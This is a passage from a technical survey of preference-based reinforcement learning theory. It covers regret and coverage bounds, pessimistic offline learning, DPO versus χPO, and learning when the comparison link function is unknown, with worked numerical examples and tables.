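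The problem is easier with numeric feedback, but still difficult. Pavlovic and colleagues report that only one earlier algorithm, from 2024, has sublinear regret for every Matérn kernel, and it needs a numeric reward at each step. It divides the space into small regions and learns a simple model for each. This approach doesn't carry over to trajectory comparisons, because it's impossible to know beforehand which regions a trajectory will cross. No polynomial-time version of the numeric algorithm is known. Faster algorithms for numeric rewards exist, but their regret bounds aren't sublinear for the roughest functions.

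PROSTO runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial has a high degree. Drawing the random functions on a fine enough grid takes on the order of $T^{18}$ operations for three inputs and $\nu \ge 1$. The paper's simulations used three inputs and took only a few hours on an ordinary processor, so they presumably used a much coarser grid. The average regret in these simulations fell towards zero. Whether a better algorithm could reach a lower exponent is an open question.

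### Finding one good policy

A developer who will deploy only the final policy may not care how bad the trajectories were during training. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for a developer who already has a set of comparisons and can collect some more. It measures *simple regret*, the difference in value between the best policy and the one the learner returns.

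Their model allows for an imperfect rater. One parameter describes how decisively the rater chooses, from choosing at random to always picking the trajectory that seems better. Another, $\lambda$, describes how well the rater knows the true reward weights. The rater's estimate of each weight has a Gaussian error with standard deviation $1/\lambda$. If two trajectories' true rewards differ by 1 and their feature difference has length 1, a rater with $\lambda = 1$ has a 16% chance of believing that the worse trajectory is better, compared with about 0.1% for $\lambda = 3$.

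The algorithm, PSPL, uses the existing comparisons to form its initial distributions over rewards and transitions. It then continues much like Dueling Posterior Sampling, and finally returns the best policy for the most probable rewards and transitions. Let $q$ bound the probability that the policy learned from the existing data alone is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best. After $T$ further comparisons, the simple regret is at most of order

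$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,S^2AH^3\log T + SAH^2\varepsilon^2}{T}},$$

ignoring constants and some logarithms. When the first term dominates, existing data that reduce $q$ from 40% to 10% halve the bound, as about four times as many new comparisons would.

The bound goes to zero as $T$ grows, which is plausible only if the new answers reflect the true rewards. If a rater misjudges the weights in the same way every time, the learner picks up those wrong weights, and asking the same rater more questions can't correct them.

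### A comparison at every step

In some applications, people compare options at each step instead of judging two complete trajectories. A shopping site might show a user two products and record which one the user clicks, and the pair shown can affect what the user looks for next. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026) study this protocol in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*. Each episode has one trajectory, which gives the learner $H$ bits instead of one. Neither protocol reduces directly to the other, because here the two options in a pair jointly determine the next state, whereas in trajectory comparison each policy produces its own trajectory.

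Tsuchiya and colleagues let the preferences change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and they don't assume a latent reward. An option's quality in a state is its Borda score there. With $K$ options in every state and known transitions, the best achievable regret is of order

$$(H^3 S K)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3},$$

up to logarithms, once there are at least as many episodes as state-option pairs. As with Borda regret in bandits, the $T^{2/3}$ growth comes from having to show poor options.

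In an MDP, showing them can also lead to bad states for the rest of the episode. If the displayed pair did not affect the next state, the factor $H^3$ would fall to $H^2$. For episodes of eight steps, the effect on later states therefore doubles the best achievable regret.

Their algorithm shows a uniformly random pair with a small fixed probability at every state it visits. One such comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the Borda scores of all $K$ options in that state. It then optimises the probabilities of visiting each state and showing each pair there, solving a convex program in every episode. A faster version updates the policy directly, but its bound is larger by a factor of $H^{1/3}K^{2/3}$. Learning unknown transitions adds only terms that grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms.

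## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Developers often train on comparisons collected beforehand, which researchers call the *offline* setting. An offline learner can't collect new comparisons for answers whose quality is uncertain, so how good a policy it learns depends on whether the dataset already contains the comparisons it needs.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that a reward model can fit such a dataset almost perfectly and still lead to a bad policy. Their example has one prompt and four options. The reward is linear in two features, with weights −1 and 0.1. (A third feature, zero for every option, only lets the weights sum to zero.)

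| Option | Features | True reward | Estimate if B beats C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.54 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −3.64 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Of the $n$ comparisons in the dataset, $n - 1$ are between A and B, and one is between B and C. B is worse than C but has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. When B wins, maximum likelihood raises the first feature's weight to 1.36, the most that the limit on the size of the weights allows. A greedy policy, which picks the option with the highest estimated reward, then chooses A, whose true reward is 1 lower than D's.

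Further comparisons between A and B don't help, because both options have the first feature. The expected shortfall approaches 0.27 as $n$ grows, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$. Like this seemingly contrived design, reward-modelling datasets contain many answers that appear in only one comparison.

### An accurate fit, measured on the wrong pairs

Maximum likelihood does converge in this example, if we measure the error on the pairs in the dataset. Let $z_i$ be the feature difference in comparison $i$, and let $\Sigma = \frac1n \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$. Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

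$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)(\hat\theta - \theta)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{n} + \lambda W^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $W$ is the largest allowed length of the weight vector, and $\lambda$ is a small number that makes the matrix invertible. With $\lambda = 0$, the square of the left-hand side is the average squared error in the reward gaps of the collected pairs. (The minimax rates for a finite set of options concern the special case where every option has its own feature.)

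With 10,000 comparisons, the first weight in the example is off by 2.36. This adds only 0.0006 to the average squared error because only one comparison depends on that weight. But the policy's shortfall depends on the reward gap between A and D, which includes the whole error of 2.36.

### Assuming the worst

The remedy is *pessimism*, which means judging each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. Ji and colleagues' cautious version of maximum likelihood uses the same idea. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm has three steps:

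1. Fit $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood, and form a confidence set of all weights whose distance from $\hat\theta$, in the norm above, is at most the error bound $f$.
2. For each policy, find the weights in the set that give it the lowest value.
3. Return the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The second step has a simple formula. Let $u_\pi$ be the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector $v$. If we ignore the separate limit on the size of the weights, the worst-case value is

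$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top u_\pi - f \sqrt{u_\pi^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} u_\pi}.$$

The square root measures coverage, and it is large when the policy depends on features that rarely differed within the collected pairs. In the example with $n = 10{,}000$ and $v = 0$, it is about 100 for A and about 1 for D. If $f$ is 0.05, the penalties are 5 and 0.05, which gives the last column of the table. The pessimistic learner picks D, although none of the comparisons included D. The many comparisons between A and B determined the value of the second feature, which is the only feature on which C and D differ.

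If the true weights are in the confidence set, the chosen policy is at least as good as its worst-case value, which is at least as high as that of the best policy $\pi^*$. The worst-case value of $\pi^*$ is too low by at most $2f$ times its coverage term, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2f \sqrt{u_{\pi^*}^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} u_{\pi^*}},$$

where $J$ is the true value. The right-hand side contains only the coverage of $\pi^*$, so the data may cover bad policies poorly. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$. If the coverage term is at most $\Lambda$, the shortfall is of order $\kappa \Lambda \sqrt{d/n}$, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

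The reference vector $v$ matters because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Suppose the only two options have features $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. No comparison between them can determine the weight of the first feature, so with $v = 0$ the penalty can be arbitrarily large for both. Setting $v$ to $(1, 0)$ removes the shared feature, and the coverage term falls to at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

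### Rankings of several answers

Annotators for InstructGPT ranked several answers at once, and its developers split each ranking of $K$ answers into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs before fitting the reward. Zhu and colleagues compare this with maximising the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the whole ranking. Both estimates converge at the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a fixed $K$, where $n$ is now the number of rankings, and both lead to a good policy when combined with pessimism. The bound for whole rankings has an extra factor of $K^2$, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof.

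With enough data, the whole-ranking estimate has the smaller variance, by an amount that depends on the rewards. If all the answers are equally good and each has its own reward, the developers' shortcut of splitting the rankings wastes little data. It needs about 4% more rankings for the same accuracy with three answers, and about 14% more with nine.

### Trajectories and general reward classes

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to trajectories and to any class of reward functions that contains the true one. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case lead over a reference distribution of trajectories, such as the one that produced the second trajectory in each pair. When the transitions are known, the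 shortfall is at most of order

$$\kappa\, C_r \sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $N$ measures the size of the reward class. If the transitions are unknown, the learner also takes the worst case over plausible transitions, which adds a second term.

To define the coverage coefficient $C_r$, let $\delta_r(\tau)$ be the true reward of a trajectory minus its reward under a candidate $r$. Then

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi^*,\, \tau' \sim \mathrm{ref}}\big[\delta_r(\tau) - \delta_r(\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(\tau, \tau') \sim \mathrm{data}}\big[(\delta_r(\tau) - \delta_r(\tau'))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

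The numerator is a candidate's error about the best policy's lead over the reference, and the denominator is its typical error on the collected pairs. Coverage is poor if some candidate has a large error on the lead but a small error on the pairs. When the best policy is the reference, $C_r$ is zero. FREEHAND's policy is therefore never worse than the reference, provided the true reward is among those it kept.

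Both the numerator and the denominator contain differences, so it isn't enough for the best policy's answers to appear often. Suppose half the comparisons pair an excellent answer with a lightly edited copy of itself, and the other half pair two other answers with each other. The dataset then contains no evidence that the excellent answer beats the other two. This can happen when developers create pairs by editing. Drawing both answers in each pair independently from the same policy prevents it, given enough data, because any two common answers will then often be compared with each other.

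Trajectories add another difficulty. In the courier example, suppose half the trajectories combine the main road with the neighbour, and the other half combine the back street with the doorstep. Each step of the best policy (main road, then doorstep) appears in half the data, so a standard offline learner, which sees a reward for every step, could work out that policy. A learner with only comparisons learns only that the road's advantage exceeds the doorstep's by 0.5. The advantages could be 1 and 0.5, their true values, or −0.5 and −1, which would make the back street, then the neighbour, the best policy. Whatever policy the learner chooses, it falls short of the best by at least 0.5 in at least one of these cases, even with unlimited data.

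Zhan and colleagues prove this in general. The per-step coverage ratio is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often that state and action appear in the data. Even if this ratio is bounded, the shortfall may never fall below a constant. Bounding the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories is enough, but that ratio can be exponentially larger. If the best policy always takes the same one of two actions and the data come from choosing between them uniformly at random for ten steps, the per-step ratio is 2 and the trajectory ratio is 1,024.

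A later algorithm, in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still assumes coverage of whole trajectories, and its authors conclude that learning from comparisons is strictly harder than standard offline reinforcement learning. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this depends on where the data come from. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories, including the courier dataset, in which the choice of road always determines the choice of drop-off. If a single policy generated the data and chose each action from the current state alone, such a link can't arise unless the state records the road. The learner then needs about

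$$\frac{H^4\, C_{\mathrm{step}}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, where $C_{\mathrm{step}}$ is the per-step ratio and each step has a reward between 0 and 1. This leaves out logarithms and constants that depend on the preference model.

For random choices between two actions, $H^4 C_{\mathrm{step}}$ is smaller than the trajectory ratio only when there are more than 17 steps. At 30 steps, it is about 1.6 million, while the trajectory ratio is about a billion. Ren and Xie also prove a matching lower bound, but for a learner that receives a noisy total score for each trajectory. Receiving a single score per trajectory instead of a reward at each step raises the smallest achievable shortfall by a factor of $H$.

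### Direct preference optimisation

Pessimistic algorithms are hard to run with neural networks. Computing FREEHAND's worst case is intractable in general, and developers of language models mostly rely on the KL penalty instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds that penalty into the loss. To derive the loss, Chen and colleagues start from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, $\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

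$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The constant $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to 1, is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap. Substituting the gap into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^- \mid x_i)}\right).$$

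If a policy doubles the winner's probability relative to the reference and halves the loser's, the implied reward gap is $\beta \log 4$. The predicted probability that the winner is chosen is then 80% at $\beta = 1$, but only 53% at $\beta = 0.1$. The policy has to move much further from the reference to imply the same preference at a smaller $\beta$.

DPO is therefore maximum likelihood under another parameterisation and has the same guarantee. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, and the policy class contains the optimal KL-regularised policy, then DPO finds that policy given unlimited comparisons. With a finite dataset, the implied reward is accurate on average over the collected pairs, but the policy may favour answers that do not appear in those pairs.

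The guarantee for the policy consequently depends on more than the coverage of the best policy. A common measure of coverage is

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, a \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right].$$

If the reference policy gives the best answer 10% of the time, a policy that always gives that answer has a coefficient of 10. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy produces one time in a million has a coefficient of a million. A pessimistic learner's bound depends on the best policy's coefficient, 10, while DPO's bound depends on the largest coefficient of any policy it could choose, here a million.

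### Replacing the KL penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the KL penalty, which it shows is too weak to act as pessimism. In the paper's example, the reference policy gives a safe answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, and otherwise gives a fourth, worthless answer. The learner knows that one of the rare answers is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which.

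With $n$ comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, DPO then gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. It also cuts the probability of the safe answer from 50% to 4%, even though people in the data usually preferred it. In practice, developers have also seen DPO lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers.

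Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that DPO needs coverage of all policies, while reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy needs only partial coverage. But this sampling doesn't help in Huang and colleagues' example, because exactly maximising the KL-regularised objective with the same wrong reward gives the same policy as DPO.

A larger $\beta$ helps. At $\beta = 0.145$, DPO gives the safe answer 94% of the time and falls short of that answer by only about 0.03. But Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which every choice of $\beta$ fails, because a small $\beta$ overfits to the mistaken reward and a large $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to the reference.

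χPO, an alternative to DPO, adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$, so the penalty grows as coverage worsens. The derivation is the same as for DPO, and the only major change to the loss is replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The logarithm remains because the derivation requires every probability to stay positive. The loss also clips very large reward gaps.

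With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy under the χ² penalty can multiply an answer's probability by at most roughly $1 + 1/\beta = 21$, compared with $e^{20}$ under the KL penalty alone. In the example, χPO gives the worthless rare answer 0.5% of the time, and its expected reward is about 0.003 below that of the safe answer.

To see why this penalty is the right size, let $e$ be the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps between pairs of answers from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error between an answer from $\pi$ and one from the reference policy is at most $e\sqrt{C^\pi}$. After subtracting the penalty, the learner can overestimate a policy by at most about

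$$e\sqrt{C^\pi} - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\, C^\pi \;\le\; \frac{e^2}{2\beta},$$

however poorly the data cover it. The penalty also makes the best policy look worse, by about $\beta C^{\pi^*}$. Choosing $\beta$ to balance the two gives a shortfall of order $e\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, in which only the coverage of the best policy appears. With rewards in $[-B, B]$, the full bound is of order

$$V e^{4B} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

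where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $V$ limits the reward gaps they can imply.

The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which the developer doesn't know. The developer can choose $\beta$ without knowing it, but the bound then contains $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$. If the coefficient is 100, the bound on the shortfall is ten times larger, and the developer would need a hundred times as many comparisons to make up for it. The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, coverage of a single policy is not enough.

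### Faster rates and lower bounds

The bounds so far require about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in reward. About $1/\varepsilon$ can suffice when the shortfall is measured in the KL-regularised objective, for the same reason that regret in this objective can grow logarithmically. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves this rate for a pessimistic algorithm with numeric rewards, along with a lower bound that also grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. It proves a similar $1/\varepsilon$ rate for comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops pessimism for fixed datasets too, which saves computation, but it measures coverage for pairs of policies.

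The 2025 analysis also shows that the coverage factor disappears for penalties such as χ². This result is weaker than it looks, because such a strong penalty keeps the policy that maximises the objective near the reference. The learner therefore no longer has to match a policy that relies on excellent answers the reference almost never gives.

Keeping labels private further increases the number of comparisons needed. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) considers a learner that sees only privatised labels, for example because a program flips some of them at random. At a strict privacy parameter of 0.1, 10,000 private comparisons are equivalent to about 110 ordinary ones in both the upper and lower bounds. The data must still cover the optimal policy.

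*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for every method, including DPO, that learns from a fixed set of $n$ Bradley–Terry comparisons between the reference policy's answers. In the worst case, and for large $n$, the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the learned one is at least of order $C/n$. Here $C$ is a local version of the coverage coefficient, and it grows as $e^R$, where $R$ limits how far the two policies' log-probabilities can differ. For $R = 10$, $e^R$ is about 22,000. An existing upper bound for a method close to DPO nearly matches this lower bound. If DPO can instead collect new comparisons from its latest policy, each update improves the coverage of the next batch, so poor initial coverage matters much less.

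These results largely settle how the error depends on the number of comparisons and on coverage, but not how it depends on saturation. The upper bound for pessimistic maximum likelihood contains $\kappa$ but the lower bound doesn't, so they differ by a factor of $\kappa^2$ in the number of comparisons needed. SE-POPO avoids an exponential factor by replacing weak opponents as it learns, which a learner with a fixed dataset can't do.

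## What can be learned when the link function is unknown

Most guarantees for policies assume that the learner knows the link function. Without it, the learner can still infer the order of the rewards from comparisons, because the better of two options wins more than half the time under any strictly increasing link. That order is enough to choose between certain outcomes, but not between a policy that always gives a middling outcome and one that sometimes gives a very good outcome and otherwise a bad one. That choice depends on the gaps between rewards, which the learner can't determine from win rates without knowing the link.

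Suppose a task can end in outcome W, M or G, with rewards of 0 for W and 1 for G. The same win rates fit a reward of either 0.3 or 0.45 for M:

| Comparison | Win rate | Gap if M is worth 0.3 | Gap if M is worth 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M over W | 60% | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| G over M | 70% | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| G over W | 80% | 1 | 1 |

In both columns the win rate rises with the gap, so each column is consistent with some increasing link function. A policy that gives G with probability 0.4 and W otherwise has an expected reward of 0.4, which is better than M if M is worth 0.3 and worse if M is worth 0.45. More comparisons between the three outcomes can't show which value is right. Comparing the policy's outcomes with M doesn't help either, because they win 52% of those duels in both cases.

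The win rates do rule out some rewards. G beats M more often than M beats W, so M must be worth less than 0.5, and any gamble with at least a 50% chance of G is better than M. Whether a gamble with a smaller chance of G is better than M depends on the link. Under the linear link, for example, M is worth one third, so the 40% gamble is better.

### What the impossibility lemmas prove

Wang and colleagues prove that a problem of this kind can defeat a learner that knows everything except the link. Their learner knows the transitions and the exact win rate of every pair, and it knows that the link is one of two functions. One candidate is the logistic function and the other consists of straight-line pieces. The three win rates are 70%, 80% and 90.3%. Under the logistic link, the middle outcome lies 62% of the way from the worst to the best, and under the other link it lies 60% of the way. A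 policy that gives the best outcome 61% of the time, and otherwise the worst, is therefore worse than the middle outcome under the logistic link and better under the other. (The printed proof gives the best outcome a probability of 39%, which makes the middle outcome better under both links. Swapping the two probabilities repairs it.)

The wrong choice in their problem loses only about 1% of the range between the worst and best outcomes. In the example with W, M and G, it loses 10% or 5%, depending on what M is worth.

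A second lemma concerns a link that the learner knows but that is flat. If the link is a step function, people always choose the better of two outcomes, so their choices reveal only the ranking. With three outcomes, the middle one's reward could be one third or two thirds of the way from the worst to the best. A coin flip between the best and the worst is better on average than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second, so the learner can't tell which to choose. Wang and colleagues state the lemma for any link whose slope has no positive lower bound, but their proof uses only the step function. A learner that knows a strictly increasing link can still invert it where it is nearly flat, given enough comparisons.

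Both lemmas show that some problems are unsolvable, but a particular problem may still be solvable. They also assume that people compare two trajectories at a time. A learner might therefore avoid these impossibility results by having people compare something else, or by working on problems with many more than three outcomes.

### Letting people compare batches

Suppose people see five outcomes from each policy and tend to prefer the batch with the higher average reward. A typical batch from the gamble contains two Gs and three Ws, for an average of 0.4. Most people will prefer this batch to five Ms if M is worth 0.3, but prefer the Ms if M is worth 0.45. The learner can interpret these preferences without knowing the link function because people have already averaged the rewards.

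A batch's average also varies by chance. If people always choose the higher average, a random batch of five outcomes from the gamble wins 66% of the time when M is worth 0.3 and 32% of the time when M is worth 0.45. With single outcomes, the gamble wins 40% of the time in both cases.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use batch comparisons to train policies with $d$ adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. Each of the $T$ iterations has three steps:

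1. Draw a random vector $v$ from a standard normal distribution, and perturb the policy by changing its parameters to $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is small.
2. Run the original and the perturbed policy $D$ times each, and have a person choose the batch with the higher average reward. Do this $N$ times with fresh batches.
3. Take a majority vote. If the perturbed policy wins, move $\theta$ by a small step in the direction of $v$. If it loses, move $\theta$ the opposite way.

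For small $\mu$, the perturbation changes the policy's value $V$ by about $\mu\, v^\top \nabla V$. The sign of this change shows whether $V$ increases along $v$, so a correct vote improves the policy when the step is small. The algorithm doesn't need the size of the change. The link only has to be smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero.

If trajectories have rewards between 0 and $H$ and the value is a smooth function of the parameters, then with a good choice of $\mu$, the expected length of the gradient at a randomly chosen iteration is at most of order

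$$\sqrt{d}\,\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

up to logarithms. More iterations reduce the first term, and more votes per iteration reduce the second. The quantity $\varepsilon_D$, called *distinguishability*, is how much better one policy must be before comparisons between batches of size $D$ reliably favour it. Zhang and Ying prove that it is at most of order $H/\sqrt{D}$, again up to logarithms, because the average reward of $D$ trajectories typically strays from the policy's value by no more than about that much.

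Under this bound, halving the last term requires batches 16 times as large. For a policy with 100 parameters, 10 steps and a logistic link, reducing each of the three terms to 1 would take about 1,000 iterations, 160,000 votes per iteration and a million trajectories per batch, ignoring constants. Even then, a small gradient only means that small changes to the parameters won't help much, and the policy could still be far from the best one.

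More votes can't make up for batches that are too small. In Zhang and Ying's example, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability $q$, and the rest of the time it earns 5 with probability 1/5 and nothing with probability 4/5. The second policy is better because its value is $1 + q$, but when people compare single trajectories under the logistic link, it loses most comparisons unless $q$ is above 0.277. If people never make mistakes, the threshold rises to 0.375. People who make fewer mistakes therefore reduce the error from voting but can make it harder to tell which policy has the higher value. Under a linear link, $\varepsilon_D$ is zero even for single trajectories.

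### Can people average a batch?

The guarantee requires large batches, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge them accurately. An earlier paper that used batches, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024), argues that comparing them is a natural task. Someone evaluating two language models would read several answers from each and decide which model is better on average. The paper argues that this shouldn't be much harder than judging single answers, unless the batches are unbearably large.

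Its own theory suggests that they might be. To ensure that the best action wins most comparisons, it uses batches of order $(R/\Delta)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward of a trajectory and $\Delta$ is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. For $R = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, that is 400 trajectories on each side of a comparison.

Neither paper tested whether people can do this, and their mistakes might not cancel out. Someone who judges a batch by its typical outcome would see two Gs and three Ws as mostly bad, and would choose the five Ms whether M is worth 0.3 or 0.45. The learner would again lack the information it needs. Batch comparisons therefore replace the assumption about the link function with one about how people combine several outcomes into one judgment.

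Zhang and Ying tested their algorithm on two simulated robots with simulated raters, whose choices followed either a logistic or a linear link. The other algorithms in the table always assumed a logistic link. ZPG, a similar method, uses the link to estimate the size of each change in value. The table shows the average total rewards of the final policies over 50 runs.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
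|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

ZPG does slightly better when its assumption is correct and worse when it isn't. The reward-model method does badly even with the correct link, so the wrong link can't be the main reason for its low scores.

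These experiments compared single trajectories, not batches. Zhang and Ying explain that this worked because the robots' movements are mostly deterministic, so one trajectory gives a lot of information about a policy. The linear link is also the one under which comparisons of single trajectories favour the better policy on average. The results show that the algorithm still works when the link changes, but the experiments don't test it where large batches are necessary.

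### Learning the link along with the policy

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps ordinary comparisons between two answers to a prompt. The goal is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose average divergence from the reference policy stays within a fixed budget. With the KL divergence, this policy has the familiar form $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ takes whatever value uses up the budget. For any policy $\pi$, define the *index*

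$$t_\pi(x,a,b) = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}.$$

For the best policy, the index equals $(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta$, and therefore

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, t_{\pi^*}(x,a,b)\big) = \Psi\big(t_{\pi^*}(x,a,b)\big).$$

Econometricians call this a *single-index model*, because the prompt and the two answers affect the choice only through one number. DPO uses the same index but assumes that $\Psi$ is logistic. Kallus lets $\Psi$ be any increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and allows the policy to be a neural network. The value of $\beta$ doesn't need to be known, because it becomes part of $\Psi$. The scale of the rewards doesn't matter either, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy within the budget unchanged.

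The sizes of the gaps between rewards still matter, even though each answer has a definite reward, because the policy spreads its probability over several answers. If the reference policy gives W, M and G equally often and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives M 18% of the time when M's reward is 0.3 and 23% when it is 0.45.

Kallus avoids the impossibility by assuming that any two indices in the class that explain the preferences equally well lead to the same policy. Specifically, if the true index is an increasing function $m$ of another policy's index, the two indices may differ only in scale. The example with W, M and G violates this assumption because $m$ turns gaps of 0.3, 0.7 and 1 into gaps of 0.45, 0.55 and 1, which changes their proportions.

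The assumption holds if there are at least three possible answers and the comparisons cover a rich enough range of gaps. The proof uses the fact that gaps add up. If $a$ leads $b$ by $u$ and $b$ leads $c$ by $v$, then $a$ leads $c$ by $u + v$, and the same must be true after applying $m$. So

$$m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).$$

When this holds for every $u$ and $v$ in a continuous range around zero, the only increasing solutions are straight lines through the origin, which change only the scale. With just W, M and G, the equation has to hold for essentially one sum, $0.3 + 0.7 = 1$, so $m$ can be nonlinear.

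Other prompts can supply the missing sums. Suppose another prompt has three answers, where the best beats the middle one 60% of the time and the middle one beats the worst 60% of the time. Each of these gaps equals the gap between M and W. If M is worth 0.3, the best and the worst differ by 0.6, so the best wins less than 70% of the time. If M is worth 0.45, they differ by 0.9, and the best wins more than 70% of the time. One more win rate determines what M is worth if the same link applies to both prompts.

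### Guarantees and experiments

Kallus proposes three ways to fit the policy:

- PSPO finds the increasing link that best fits the data for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood.
- OSPO estimates the win rate at each value of the index from comparisons with similar values, and uses these estimates in the likelihood.
- RSPO doesn't estimate a link. It looks for an index that is higher for pairs whose first answer won than for pairs whose first answer lost.

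All three converge to the best policy if that policy is in the class and the data cover the answers that the reference policy gives. There is no convergence rate for PSPO. For OSPO, when the policy class is simple and the link is smooth enough, the error in the policy shrinks as $\sqrt{v \log n / n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $v$ measures the complexity of the class. Up to the logarithm, this is the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate for a known link. OSPO achieves this rate because errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect on the policy.

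The error falls more slowly for richer classes. In one example, it falls as $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and as $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO. Both rates require a stronger version of the assumption about indices, under which policies that fit the preferences almost equally well must have nearly proportional indices. The theorems also assume exact optimisation, which isn't realistic for neural networks.

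In experiments, Kallus varied the link from logistic to one with two steps. At the extreme setting, a reward gap of 1 gives a 56% win rate and a gap of 2 gives 94%. A learner that assumed Bradley–Terry would estimate the second gap to be more than 11 times as large as the first. On simulated problems with ten actions and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well under the logistic link. DPO got worse as the link changed, while OSPO had the highest reward throughout. RSPO also got worse, because its practical version uses a logistic loss.

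A small test with the language model Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern over four runs, although OSPO and PSPO were unstable and RSPO was the steadiest of the three. A reward model and an artificial link generated the preferences in this test, so every pair followed the same link.

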